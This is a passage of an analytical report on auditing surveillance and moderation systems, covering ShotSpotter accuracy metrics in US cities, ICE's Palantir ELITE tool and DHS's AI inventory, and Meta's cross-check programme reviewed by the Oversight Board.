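The MacArthur Justice Center, a legal advocacy group, had already analysed the same dispatch database for July 2019 to April 2021. Its lawyers presented the results in a brief supporting Williams's request for a hearing on ShotSpotter's reliability. The group found that 85.6% of alerts led to no criminal case report. Its other main figure was 89%, which a fact sheet from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2026) describes as the share of alerts that "resulted in no gun-related crime". This overstates the finding, because the records show only that officers did not log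 such a crime. The two Chicago studies agree closely, but they share a database and most of their dates, so neither is much of an independent check on the other.

Edgeworth Economics' rebuttal, *Independent Analysis of the MacArthur Justice Center Study on ShotSpotter in Chicago*, calls it baseless to treat a missing police report as a measure of accuracy. The objection is good, but Edgeworth's own audit has the same weakness in the opposite direction, because it treats a missing complaint as a sign of accuracy.

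The Inspector General's staff also found a practice that appears in no manual. They read 72 stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter but did not match a particular alert. In ten, officers had cited the general frequency of alerts in the neighbourhood as a reason to stop someone or pat them down. In one case, a man had raised his middle finger at a passing patrol. The officers noticed a heavy object in his pocket and cited the many alerts nearby as grounds for suspecting a gun, but they found no weapon. Ten reports are too few to give a rate, but they show that some officers used the number of past alerts, true or false, to help decide whether to stop someone or pat them down.

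### New York's contract formula

In New York, auditors could compare the two ways of counting within one city. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, published in June 2024, sets out the formula by which the police judge whether ShotSpotter meets its 90% target:

alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed)

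In Manhattan in February 2022, ShotSpotter sent 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed five. Its score was 105 ÷ 135, or 78%, which was below the target. False alerts do not lower the score. ShotSpotter usually met the target elsewhere. If a borough's score is below the target in at least two months of a quarter, the city receives a credit worth two weeks' fees.

The auditors then looked up what officers had found. They started with September 2022 and July 2022, picking July because it had the lowest performance rate, and later added January to June 2023. Between 8% and 20% of alerts became confirmed shootings, depending on the month. The police count an alert as confirmed if they find a gun, casings, video, a victim or a witness, make an arrest on the spot, or receive a 911 call about a shooting. The months were not a random sample, though the six added later had lower confirmation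 rates than the first two.

The fullest breakdown is for June 2023, when officers confirmed 122 of 940 alerts, judged 47 unfounded (for example, because the noise was firecrackers), and could not establish anything about the other 771. They spent about 427 hours on the alerts they did not confirm.

### One month, four scores

Those 940 alerts are enough to illustrate the dispute. The Comptroller did not list the shootings that ShotSpotter missed or wrongly dismissed that month, so this example assumes 26. It also assumes that police complained about false alerts at the average rate in Edgeworth's data, 0.36%, or about three complaints. Edgeworth's reports give no formula, so the second and third rows use the simplest one that fits their description.

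| What counts | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| New York's contract formula | 940 ÷ (940 + 26) | 97.3% |
| Accuracy, subtracting false alerts that police report to the company | (940 − 3) ÷ 966 | 97.0% |
| Accuracy, subtracting every alert that officers judged unfounded | (940 − 47) ÷ 966 | 92.4% |
| Alerts for which officers found evidence | 122 ÷ 940 | 13.0% |

The microphones, software and reviewers are the same in every row. Nearly all of the gap comes from the 771 alerts for which officers could neither confirm nor rule out gunfire, which the first three rows count as gunfire and the last does not. If the officers were right about the other 169 alerts, the true share of all alerts caused by gunfire could be anywhere from 13% to 95%.

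Under the contract formula, false alerts can also raise the company's score. If the company had sent police another 1,000 alerts that month, all for fireworks, its score would have risen to 98.7%, while the share of alerts with evidence would have dropped to 6.3%.

### Why a missing casing proves little

SoundThinking's (2024) main reply about those unsettled alerts, made in a letter to the Comptroller, was that a real shooting often leaves nothing for an officer to find. Revolvers do not eject their casings. A gun fired from a car may drop them inside it, and some shooters pick them up because investigators can trace them. Most bullets hit nobody, wounded people leave, and witnesses may be afraid to talk. SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* goes further by treating the alert itself, with its recording, time and location, as evidence of gunfire.

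The points about casings and witnesses are right, so New York's figures can't be read as an 87% error rate. But using an alert as proof of gunfire is circular, because the dispute is about whether alerts are correct. The company's argument that most gunfire goes unreported to 911 is also partly circular. To support it, the company has cited a Brookings Institution study that used ShotSpotter's own data, in which any false alerts would look like shootings that nobody reported.

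The company also sent the Comptroller recordings of unconfirmed alerts in which, it said, even an untrained listener could recognise gunshots. The recordings may well show that some unconfirmed alerts were real. But the company chose them, so independent experts would need to listen to a random sample to estimate how many were.

Some evidence suggests that the false-alert rate is higher than the 0.36% in Edgeworth's data. In June 2023 New York officers judged 5% of alerts unfounded, about fourteen times that rate, though this was one city in one month. Brooklyn Defender Services (BDS), a public defenders' office that wants the city to drop ShotSpotter, obtained the NYPD's tracking spreadsheet through a records request. It covers 75,266 alerts from March 2015 to August 2024, of which the police had confirmed 16.57%. The confirmed share falls when alerts surge around 4 July and New Year's Eve,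 as one would expect if reviewers were classifying fireworks as gunfire. BDS also cites an analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts that matched 16% of Boston's alerts to fireworks, backfiring vehicles and other everyday noises. BDS calls the unconfirmed alerts "largely false", but the spreadsheet cannot establish this because the police entered "FALSE" for any alert they could not confirm.

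### Pittsburgh's comparison with 911 calls

A later audit dealt with the casing problem by comparing alerts with 911 calls about gunfire, since officers have the same difficulty finding evidence when they respond to either. The Pittsburgh City Controller's *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* (2025) reports that 16% of ShotSpotter alerts led to a police report and 25% were unfounded, compared with 14% and 24% of the 911 calls.

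The main finding was that 63% of alerts from 2018 to 2023 were "productive", against 61% of calls. Both figures are high because the auditors counted "no report needed" as productive. That label covered 45% of alerts and could easily describe a street where officers found nothing. The comparison with calls is more useful because it supports the company's view that a low rate of evidence is normal for reports of gunfire. It doesn't show that the alerts are accurate, though, because residents also mistake fireworks for guns. The sensors also cover only about a third of the city, while people can call from anywhere.

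Pittsburgh's 911 calls about gunfire fell by about half between 2017 and 2024, while confirmed gunshot injuries stayed at around 200 a year. The Ford School fact sheet describes a 42.1% drop in Detroit, which reversed the following year, and attributes it to people reporting less. Reduced reporting could distort the audits. In New York a 911 call can confirm an alert, and 73% of the confirmed alerts in June 2023 had one. If residents stop calling because they assume the microphones have already alerted the police, the share of alerts that are confirmed will fall even if ShotSpotter is as accurate as before.

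San Francisco has also reviewed ShotSpotter. The city's Board of Supervisors voted in March 2026 to adopt the findings of a surveillance report on the system, according to SoundThinking's *San Francisco’s Biannual Audit of ShotSpotter Technology*.

None of the city audits examined how reviewers reach their decisions. An auditor who knew only that officers had found nothing could not tell whether the algorithm had mistaken a firework for a gun or a reviewer had overruled the algorithm. The manual contains the reviewers' instructions but no record of how often following them led to a mistake. Linking the manual to the audits would require matching the company's records of how the algorithm and the reviewer labeled each alert with police records of what officers found.

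### What the NYPD now discloses

The Comptroller advised the NYPD not to renew the contract without a fuller evaluation, but the department rejected that advice. A city law requires the department to publish a policy for each surveillance technology it uses. *ShotSpotter* (2026), the latest version of its policy for this system, is dated 4 February and states that "trained human analysts review all incident data" and can tell gunfire from fireworks or a car backfiring. It does not explain how they tell the difference, how sure they must be or how often they overrule the software.

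A draft of the NYPD's policy said that ShotSpotter does not use artificial intelligence or machine learning, although the Policing Project had described an "AI-enhanced algorithm" in 2019. The NYPD removed the sentence after a public commenter pointed out that the terms have no standard definition, but it did not add a description of the software that classifies sounds. Anyone relying on the policy would conclude that people check everything the sensors pick up. In a court complaint it filed, however, ShotSpotter described software that filters out likely fireworks and helicopters before any person listens.

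## ICE's ELITE tool: a leaked user guide and the government's AI inventory

Like the NYPD's policy on ShotSpotter, the US Department of Homeland Security's public entry on a tool called ELITE is incomplete. It leaves out most of what officers do with the tool. ELITE stands for Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement. The data-analysis company Palantir built it for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the part of the department that arrests and deports people. A leaked user guide and the department's entry came out within two weeks of each other in January 2026, and a reader could easily think they described two different products.

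### The user guide

404 Media, a technology news site, published the fullest account of the guide, *‘ELITE’*, on 15 January. It published a retyped copy of the guide on 30 January in *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*.

An officer can start from a map of people whom ICE may want to detain and filter it under headings such as "Location", "Operations" and "Criminality". The officer then picks people one by one, or draws a shape on the map to see everyone inside it. ELITE also accepts searches by name, date of birth or Alien Number (the code the government gives each immigrant), for up to 50 people at once.

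Selecting a person opens a dossier with a photo, date of birth, Alien Number and full address. The dossier also shows the source of the address and a confidence score out of 100, which depends on that source and how recent the address is. The guide's two examples are 98.95 and 77.25. Sources include the Department of Health and Human Services, U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services, and "CLEAR", probably the Thomson Reuters product of that name. Officers build a list of targets, a supervisor approves the selections, and a team goes out to make the arrests. The guide reminds officers to "confirm removability prior to action", which means checking that the law allows ICE to deport the person.

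The score rates only the address, so someone with every right to stay in the country could score 98.95. An ICE officer testified that the tool "gives you a probability", but it is unclear whether a score of 77.25 means a 77% chance that the person lives there. The score is based on the source and age of a record, and it is a probability only if it matches how often people turn out to live at the listed addresses. ICE could check this by taking 1,000 addresses that score about 77 and seeing whether about 770 of the people live there. Neither ICE nor Palantir has published such a check.

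One filter, "Special Operations", brings up "groups of pre-defined aliens specifically targeted by Leadership for action". EFF, a digital-rights group, quotes an instruction to disable filters to "display all targets within a Special Operations dataset". The Immigration Policy Tracking Project summarises this as turning off normal safeguards, which may be an overstatement. Disabling a filter lengthens the list, but it removes a safeguard only if the filter was keeping out people whom ICE should leave alone, and the quoted line doesn't show whether it was.

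The guide does not name ELITE's developer. 404 Media's reporters linked the tool to Palantir by matching the tool's unusual full name to an addendum to a Palantir contract, worth $29.9 million and starting in September 2025. Palantir has since discussed the tool by name, and the department lists the company as the vendor.

### The inventory entry

Federal agencies must publish a yearly list of their uses of artificial intelligence. According to the ELITE entry in DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, released on 28 January, the tool uses commercially available language models to extract hard-to-read addresses from rap sheets and warrants, and officers review the resulting leads and decide which to act on. The tool had been operating since 7 June 2025, more than seven months before the inventory was released.

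The department put ELITE in a category called "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact". It reasoned that the tool's outputs are "limited to normalized address data" (addresses in a standard format) and are not a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people. According to the department, officers validate the outputs first and base enforcement decisions on a full investigation. The department did not respond to questions from 404 Media about the guide or from the trade publication FedScoop about the inventory.

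The "high-impact" category comes from a 2025 memo by the White House's Office of Management and Budget. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), a use of AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Under the memo, law-enforcement uses qualify by default, but agency officials may decide that a particular use does not.

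An agency with a high-impact tool must test it before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it for harm and train the people who use it. The agency must also provide a fail-safe, a way for people to appeal and a way for users to give feedback. The budget office told agencies to stop using any high-impact tool that did not meet these conditions by 3 April 2026. *From Records to Raids*, a legal analysis by Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026), concludes that the memo probably requires none of this for ELITE because of how the department classified it, and that it is unclear whether anyone can challenge the classification.

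### Whether the two accounts conflict

In March 2026 a third account appeared when Palantir (2026) replied to questions from EFF. The three overlap less than one would expect.

| Feature | User guide | Inventory entry | Palantir's letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses | From government agencies and "CLEAR" | Extracted from rap sheets and warrants by language models | "Likely addresses of specific individuals" |
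| Confidence score | Out of 100, from source and date | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Searching an area | Officer draws a shape on a map | Not mentioned | Denies "mass prioritization" of places |
| Whether ICE may deport the person | Officer must confirm | Not mentioned | Data on court-ordered stays and legal status included |
| Checks | Supervisor approves selections | Officers review leads | Permanent log of all activity |

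On a narrow reading, the guide and the inventory are compatible. The inventory lists uses of AI, and the department counts the language models as the AI. A map with filters needs no AI, and a simple formula could calculate a score from a record's source and date. The guide would then describe the whole product, and the inventory entry would describe one component. Writing for the American Civil Liberties Union, Feng and Stanley (2026) argue in *All the Ways Palantir is Assisting Trump’s Abusive Removal Campaign* that the inventory seems to understate the product's scope and power considerably. That is true of the product, but an inventory of AI doesn't have to describe the parts that don't use AI.

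The department's justification sometimes describes ELITE as a whole and sometimes only the language models within it. Another field of the same entry lists ELITE's outputs as "enriched leads that include AI-extracted addresses", which officers share between offices to coordinate operations. A lead is a person to pursue, and an address is one fact about that person. According to Palantir's letter, the tool also holds information on whether a court has blocked someone's removal. The claim that outputs are limited to addresses can therefore be true of the language models but not of ELITE.

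The department has good grounds for saying that an address does not decide whether ICE may deport someone, since that depends on the person's immigration record. But an address could easily be the principal basis for deciding which building to send a team to at dawn. The department's justification refers only to "enforcement decisions" in general, without distinguishing between the two.

The share of ELITE's addresses that comes from the language models is not public. If health and immigration agencies supply most of them ready-made, the department has a better case that its AI plays a small part. But the budget office's rules would then not apply to most of the tool, however officials classified it, because the rules cover AI and not databases.

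### An officer's testimony

In October 2025, immigration officers waited in unmarked cars outside an apartment complex in Woodburn, Oregon. They broke a van's window and pulled out a 45-year-old woman. Her lawyers say officers arrested more than 30 other people in the same operation. In early December, a deportation officer identified in court records as JB testified about the operation, and 404 Media bought the transcript.

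JB compared ELITE to Google Maps and said it "tells you how many people are living in this area" and how likely they are to be there. JB explained that officers would go to a denser area rather than to a house with one pin and a 10% likelihood that the person lived there. JB also suggested that officers had used ELITE to find leads for the Woodburn raid.

Palantir says the tool is meant to locate known individuals who meet the criteria for removal, such as people with final removal orders or serious criminal charges. EFF argues that the testimony and the guide directly contradict this. They do conflict with Palantir's account, but more over how the tool is used than over its purpose, since a tool built to find individuals can also show officers where many of them live. The guide has instructions for drawing a shape around an area, so the product supports this use and Palantir's description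 is incomplete. The testimony comes from one officer and concerns one raid, so it can't show how often ICE works this way.

The most quoted phrase from the case is much weaker evidence of what ELITE does than JB's remarks about dense areas. An officer had called the area "target rich" in a text thread. Feng and Stanley connect the phrase with the tool, as do Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues. But according to 404 Media's account of the transcript, JB attributed it to licence plate checks, in which officers had found vehicles registered to people with "a criminal or immigration nexus". The passage of the judge's opinion quoted in Techdirt's *Oregon Federal Judge Says ICE’s Warrantless Arrests Are Illegal* also describes officers scanning plates outside apartment complexes.

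Judge Mustafa Kasubhai issued an order in February 2026, and the government appealed the preliminary injunction in April (Yoder, 2026, *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*).

### Medicaid files and voter rolls

Lawsuits have also revealed information about the data behind ELITE. In December 2025 Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in California, allowed health officials to give ICE the home addresses and certain other details of immigrants without lawful status who were on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In January the officials sent far more. One file covered millions of people, some of them in the country legally, and another, about refugees in Minnesota, included US citizens.

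ICE then gave Palantir data that ICE should not have had. This became public in July 2026, when more than 20 Democratic state attorneys general filed a motion, as reported in NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (Joffe-Block, 2026). The states had asked how the government made sure Palantir deleted the data. The government answered that ICE had sent the data over a Microsoft Teams chat and that it was deleted from the chat. Deleting a message does not remove saved copies. A redacted transcript turned over in the case appears to show ICE staff asking Palantir to delete the file.

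Health officials sent ICE the same oversized file again by mistake. Alberto Briseno, an ICE section chief, declared that staff had deleted this second copy and had not used it for law enforcement. A day later, a wider search found that half a dozen users still had the January file. Briseno told the court about the "technological difficulties" of promising that ICE had found every version.

These filings undercut Palantir's assurance that data from other departments reaches ICE under sharing agreements and in line with privacy law, because the agreement with the health agency did not stop the wrong file from reaching the company. They do not prove that the January file entered ELITE. The government has responded by asking the judge to widen the categories of people whose data ICE may receive.

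Democracy Forward, a legal group, sued ICE under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained internal reports. *ICE shared voter data with Peter Thiel’s Palantir, new documents show* (Knutson, 2026) quotes one from July 2026, which lists voter data from six states, including Michigan and Georgia, as "pending Palantir entry" into ELITE. This wording does not establish whether anyone ever loaded the data. The inventory entry names one ICE database and refers to "multiple sources", but does not mention Medicaid or voters.

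Knutson also points to court filings alleging that ICE stored dossiers in ELITE on people who observe its operations. Palantir told Wired that it hosts the tool but does not control or retain the data. Joffe-Block (2026) reports in *ICE denies having a protester database* that the department denies keeping a database of protesters, although federal officials have acknowledged collecting information on some of them.

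The observers' case in Maine shows how far a department's statement can differ from its own records. Early in 2026, government lawyers told the court that agents' threats against observers were empty and contrary to policy. By October the observers had obtained documents and testimony. Their *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026) says that one agent created a record on an observer that led to the observer and a spouse being detained at the border. It also says the department's designated witness testified that threatening someone with a domestic-terrorist designation could be an appropriate technique. The motion is one side's argument, but it cites depositions that the government can check. The record it describes was in two older databases, not in ELITE.

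Just Futures Law, an immigrant-rights group, has sued ICE and the department for more records. 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE* lists what the group wants, including the Palantir contracts, training material and agreements between agencies. Those agreements could settle whether a federal law on computer matching covers ELITE. Under that law, an agency that runs a "matching program" on people's records must notify them and let them verify the information before it acts against them. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues found no public sign of such notices for ELITE and no public matching agreement, but could not establish from public records that the law covers the tool.

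### The missing privacy assessment

US agencies normally publish a privacy impact assessment for a system that handles personal data. In September, Loftus (2026) reported in The Intercept article *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* that the department had never published one for ELITE. Mary Ellen Callahan, a former senior official at the department, told Loftus that the tool had skipped the usual process for preventing abuse.

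Five ICE officials from different regions said ELITE is standard on every deportation officer's phone. One officer hired in the recent recruitment drive said new staff could open it before their background checks were complete. These accounts of access come from anonymous sources, but anyone can check that no assessment has been published. The department and Palantir did not respond to The Intercept.

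Officials have disclosed more to companies that want to sell to them. At a border-security trade show in Phoenix in May 2026, a senior ICE official described how Palantir's systems in effect put a list of 20 million people on officers' iPhones. 404 Media's *ICE Agents Have List of 20 Million People on Their iPhones* draws on interviews with four people who attended. The inventory gives no figure for how many people the tool covers.

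### Mobile Fortify

The officers in Woodburn also pointed a face-recognition app, Mobile Fortify, at the woman they had pulled from the van. The app is a useful comparison because the department applied the label to it but not to ELITE.

ICE's facial recognition app also became public through a leak. In June 2025, 404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People* described internal emails telling deportation staff that they could use a phone camera to identify people by their face or fingerprints. The app sends the images to a system that Customs and Border Protection, a sister agency, normally uses for travellers entering or leaving the country.

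An internal privacy analysis from May 2025 showed that a full privacy assessment was required, but the department's privacy officers decided that existing documents were sufficient. In a letter with some two dozen other groups, the privacy group EPIC (2025) objected that the document the department relied on covers people whom ICE is already investigating or may deport. Immigration officers can scan the face of anyone they meet, and the analysis allows the department to keep photos, including those of US citizens, for 15 years. The groups also cited a 2023 department directive that bars using face recognition as the sole basis for enforcement, and asked whether it was still in force.

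In January 2026 the inventory listed Mobile Fortify as high-impact and in use since May 2025. Because of that label, ICE had to report on the required safeguards, in fields it could leave blank for ELITE. Outsiders therefore learned from an official disclosure, not a leak, that ICE had not finished its impact assessment or its plans for monitoring harm. It also had no adequate fail-safe and no way for a person to contest a result.

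### What the department changed in July

The department posted a revised inventory in July 2026, months after the April deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had generally filled in the safeguards for high-impact tools. One entry, a Transportation Security Administration screening tool called "Answer Engine", moved up to high-impact. The January version had listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as not yet deployed, but in the revision ICE gave it a start date of June 2025.

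Other changes removed information. Customs and Border Protection downgraded an app for checking travellers' identity without giving a reason and deleted its earlier description of the safeguards. The department also downgraded a visa database used by its immigration-applications agency, explaining that the tool is an advanced search function and not a principal basis for any decision. ICE moved a licence-plate reader back to "pilot" status, which can exempt a tool from the safeguards, and deleted the reader's safeguard fields. The department deleted a customer-service assistant from the list and retired four other uses, including ICE's "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. FedScoop reports no change to ELITE.

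Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, told FedScoop that when the department decides a system is lower risk, "the file gets thinner". Any disclosure in which an organisation classifies itself has this weakness. Officials choose which part of a product counts as AI and whether that part is high-impact, and those decisions determine how much they must publish. They can exempt a system by writing a paragraph, whereas labelling it high-impact brings months of work and a public list of unfinished tasks. In January the department listed 51 active uses as high-impact and exempted another 46 that the rules had presumed were high-impact.

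Exemptions can be reasonable, and people can dispute those that have a written justification, as they have with ELITE's. The public list also excludes sensitive uses. Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues* summarises a report in which three advocacy groups say that an undisclosed internal inventory lists more than 60 uses.

### Audits so far

Nobody outside the government and Palantir has tested ELITE. Human Rights Watch could download the Xinjiang police app, but ELITE runs on phones that ICE issues to its officers, and a black-box test would require an officer's account. An auditor could use Palantir's activity log to see which areas officers searched and whom they selected, but would also need records of whom ICE teams found at each address to measure errors.

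The AI inventories stem from a 2020 presidential order. In 2023, long before ELITE, the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported that most agencies' inventories were incomplete or inaccurate. The department's inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, began a more relevant audit on 4 February 2026. In a letter to two senators who had requested an audit, Cuffari (2026) wrote that it would examine how the department collects, shares and secures personal and biometric data for immigration enforcement, and whether these practices are legal. That could cover the Medicaid transfers and the missing privacy assessment, but the stated aim doesn't include the accuracy of address scores or the choice of areas to raid. The inspector general had not published the results by early December 2026.

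## Facebook's cross-check programme: a leak that led to an inquiry with inside access

The leak about ELITE has yet to produce a published audit, but a leak at Facebook (renamed Meta in October 2021) led within fifteen months to a detailed inquiry by reviewers who could question the company and read internal papers. They examined cross-check, a programme that protects politicians, celebrities, advertisers and other listed users when their posts seem to break the rules. Their account of the programme was far fuller than press reports of the leak, but Meta refused to tell them who was on the list.

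### How cross-check works

When software or a moderator decides that an ordinary user's post breaks Facebook's or Instagram's rules, Meta usually removes it or covers it with a warning. If the poster's account is on a cross-check list, the post stays up while more people review it. The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, published in December 2022, gives the fullest account of what happens next. Facebook set up the Board to review its moderation decisions and advise it on policy.

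A regional team checks the post first. If it agrees that the post breaks the rules, it passes the case to the Early Response Team, the first group that can order a removal. This team can also make exceptions that ordinary moderators can't, such as for newsworthy posts. Difficult cases go to policy, legal and communications staff, and a few reach the company's leaders.

If a reviewer at any stage finds no violation, the process ends and the post stays up. If each reviewer independently made the wrong call one time in ten, a harmless post flagged by software would have a 1% chance of removal after two extra reviews, while a post that broke the rules would have a 19% chance of staying up. With four extra reviews, the rule-breaking post's chance of staying up would rise to 34%. Meta told the Board that it preferred mistakenly leaving posts up to mistakenly removing them because of "the perception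 of censorship".

In 2021 Meta added a second route, which covers posts from any user. An algorithm picks out flagged posts that seem likely to have been flagged by mistake or to reach many people. The Board understood the change to be partly a response to criticism of the lists.

| | Posts from listed accounts | Posts the algorithm picks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra human review | Guaranteed | Only if reviewers have time |
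| If nobody has reviewed the post | It stays up | Meta enforces the first decision after two to four days |
| Review by staff who can make exceptions | Always, before any removal | Seldom |
| Share of flagged posts that reviewers cleared | 30% to 90%, depending on the period | About 70% to 80% |

A shortage of reviewers therefore helps listed users and hurts everyone else. When the queue grows, listed users' posts stay up longer while they wait for review. Meta takes down other users' posts without review, even though reviewers clear most of the ones they check.

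### What Facebook had told the Board

Cross-check dates from 2013, according to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*. The Board learned of it only in 2021, while considering whether Facebook had been right to suspend Donald Trump. Facebook had asked the Board how to treat political leaders' accounts without mentioning its special system for high-profile users. It described cross-check only after the Board asked whether Trump's accounts had gone through ordinary moderation.

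In its May 2021 decision on Trump, the Oversight Board told Facebook to explain the programme's standards and report how often cross-check got decisions wrong compared with ordinary moderation. According to the Board's *To Treat Users Fairly, Facebook Must Commit to Transparency*, Facebook described the system but did not give the criteria for listing an account, and it declined to report error rates. Facebook also said that cross-check applied to a "small number of decisions".

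Facebook had repeatedly told the public that the same policies applied to everyone. The Oversight Board later called such statements misleading, because few posts reached a reviewer who could apply all the policies.

### The Haugen documents

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal began publishing reports based on internal documents from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee. The angry-emoji findings came from the same documents. Haugen also gave documents to a congressional committee. FOX6's *Facebook Oversight Board criticizes company for not being ‘fully forthcoming’* quotes her as saying that they proved Facebook had misled people about its research on children's safety and hateful content.

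The Journal reported that cross-check covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. According to The Week's *Facebook reportedly has a 'secret elite' of users*, the Journal also found that Facebook had "whitelisted" some users, making them immune from enforcement, and that most of the posts cross-check flagged got no further review. An internal review had called the practice a "breach of trust". Other documents showed that some employees thought whitelisting was "not publicly defensible". The documents also showed that some users had 24 hours to edit or delete a post before facing a penalty.

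The best-known example concerned the Brazilian footballer Neymar, who had posted a video containing intimate images of another person without their consent. According to an internal review, people viewed the video 56 million times before Facebook removed it more than a day later.

Facebook denied having "two systems of justice" but admitted that its enforcement needed improvement, Fox Business reported in *Facebook denies having '2 systems of justice' for users*. Meta later said that about 660,000 users and entities, such as pages and groups, were on the list on 16 October 2021. That is a ninth of the Journal's figure, but both could be right, because most employees could add an account to the list until September 2020, and Meta may have cut it afterwards or counted only some types of protection. Meta does not explain the difference on its page.

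The Oversight Board publicly demanded an explanation, and Facebook briefed it the next day. In October 2021 the Board reported that Facebook had "not been fully forthcoming" about cross-check and had sometimes left out relevant information. Facebook admitted it should not have used the phrase "small number of decisions". Cross-check accounted for a tiny share of all moderation decisions, but some of the listed accounts had enormous audiences, so the number of decisions was a poor measure of how many people saw the posts.

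Haugen went further, saying the company had repeatedly "lied" to the Board. The Board's published account supports a charge of misleading omissions but does not establish that anyone meant to deceive.

### What Meta let the Board see

On 28 September 2021, a week after the Board's public demand, Facebook asked the Board to advise it on cross-check. Clegg (2021), who ran Facebook's global affairs, wrote in *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* that the company was "proactively asking" for input.

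Facebook agreed to hand over the cross-check documents that the Journal had reported on. According to The Verge Today's *Meta oversight board cross check program report recommendations* (2022), the Board received thousands of pages and four briefings. It also asked Meta 74 questions. Meta answered 58 fully and 11 partly, sometimes taking months, and left five unanswered.

The inquiry was an inside-access audit with some features of a commissioned one, since Meta requested it, wrote the three questions it was meant to answer and funds the Board. The Board still went well beyond those questions and published harsh criticism. However, it could not compel Meta to answer its questions or to follow its advice, which Meta describes as "non-binding".

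When the Oversight Board asked for the list of protected accounts, Meta refused, citing users' privacy, although the Board had legal advice that safeguards could have reduced the privacy concerns. Almost five months after the first request, Meta supplied a version without names that gave each account's type, country and language, and whether Meta considered it "civic" or a "partner". A quarter of the Instagram accounts had no specific country or language and belonged to neither group.

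The term "partner" covered both news organisations and celebrities, so the Board could not check whether a country's journalists and dissidents had the same protection as its officials. Meta also did not tell the Board how many accounts were completely exempt from particular rules. The leak had at least identified some of the people who benefited. It also provided employees' frank opinions of the programme and the figure of 56 million views, which the Board had to take from a newspaper.

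### Who got on the list, and for whose benefit

The inquiry added the most detail on how Meta chose accounts for the programme. The categories included governments, media organisations, businesses, people whose posts Meta had often removed by mistake, and accounts that posed a legal risk. Meta also considered how senior an executive would have to get involved if it wrongly removed something. It tagged mistakes likely to reach the chief executive as "extremely high severity".

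Businesses could qualify for the list based on how much money they spent or generated on Meta's platforms. A dedicated team made sure all eligible government officials were on it, but Meta had no comparable system for finding journalists or human rights defenders. One employee could add an account without anyone else's review.

The United States and Canada had 9% of Facebook's monthly users, 20% of the listed accounts and 42% of the posts that went through list-based review. Meta's average revenue per person there was about 12 times that in the Asia-Pacific region. These figures alone are weak evidence of a commercial motive, since many globally famous people and companies are American. The selection criteria are much stronger evidence, and they support the Oversight Board's conclusion that the programme seemed "more directly structured" to serve business concerns than human rights.

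The Board also learned how long posts stayed up. Meta aimed to finish the regional team's review within 12 to 120 hours, depending on the severity of the suspected violation, but a final decision took more than five days on average. The average was about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 days for posts from Afghanistan and Syria, and one post spent 222 days in the queue.

Meta said the posts that waited longest were of low severity. But posting intimate images without consent is a serious violation, and Meta blamed a backlog for the delay in Neymar's case. Meta also told the Board that most views happen soon after a post goes up, so removing it after 12 days does little to limit its audience.

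When 30% of flagged posts were found acceptable, the other 70% had broken the rules and stayed up during the review. These shares depend on the reviewers being right. As with ShotSpotter's reviewers, a reversal shows that two judgments differed, but not which was correct. Meta gave the Board no evidence that it measured the accuracy of cross-check decisions.

Meta largely confirmed the leak's account of whitelisting. It called the exemptions "technical corrections" and said they blocked about a thousand enforcement actions a day. Each exempted one account from one rule, but different teams had given some accounts several exemptions, so those accounts had escaped many kinds of enforcement. Meta described this as inadvertent.

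The Board was also able to follow up the Neymar story by asking Meta what penalty he had received. Meta eventually disclosed that it had only removed the content, although the normal penalty was to disable the account. Meta later signed a deal with him to stream games on Facebook. The order of events does not prove that the prospect of a deal influenced the penalty.

### A million mistakes a day

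Meta's best defence is the volume of moderation. It told the Board that it made about 100 million enforcement attempts a day. Even if 99% were correct, the Board calculated, that would leave a million mistakes:

100,000,000 × 0.01 = 1,000,000

Some of these mistakes do damage. Meta may remove a report by a journalist in a war zone because it names a banned armed group, or a patient's photograph about breast cancer. Meta says it designed cross-check to prevent such errors, and the Board agreed that some safeguard was necessary. The Board had dealt with cases in which Meta wrongly removed news reporting and health information.

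Cross-check could have corrected only a small share of these mistakes. About 0.01% of the content flagged for enforcement reached reviewers who could consider context and make exceptions, or about 10,000 posts a day if each enforcement attempt concerned one post. If every review had corrected a mistake, cross-check would have fixed about 1% of the million daily mistakes.

The figures are therefore a good argument for better moderation of everyone's posts, but they cannot justify reserving places for valuable advertisers. The 99% is also only an illustration, because Meta was still developing a way to measure mistaken removals across the whole system. The Verge Today points out that comparing cross-check's accuracy with that of ordinary moderation might have shown that Meta was either wrongly flagging many ordinary users' posts or being too lenient with famous users.

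### What Meta changed

The Board made 32 recommendations. In March 2023 Meta promised to adopt 11 fully and 15 partly, rejected five and said it was still assessing one. Meta agreed to clear the backlog, set clear criteria for exemptions and give outside researchers a way to obtain data. It also agreed not to leave potentially severe violations untouched during a review, and said it already removed some "extremely high severity" posts at that stage. But the Board's opinion describes posts as fully accessible throughout the review.

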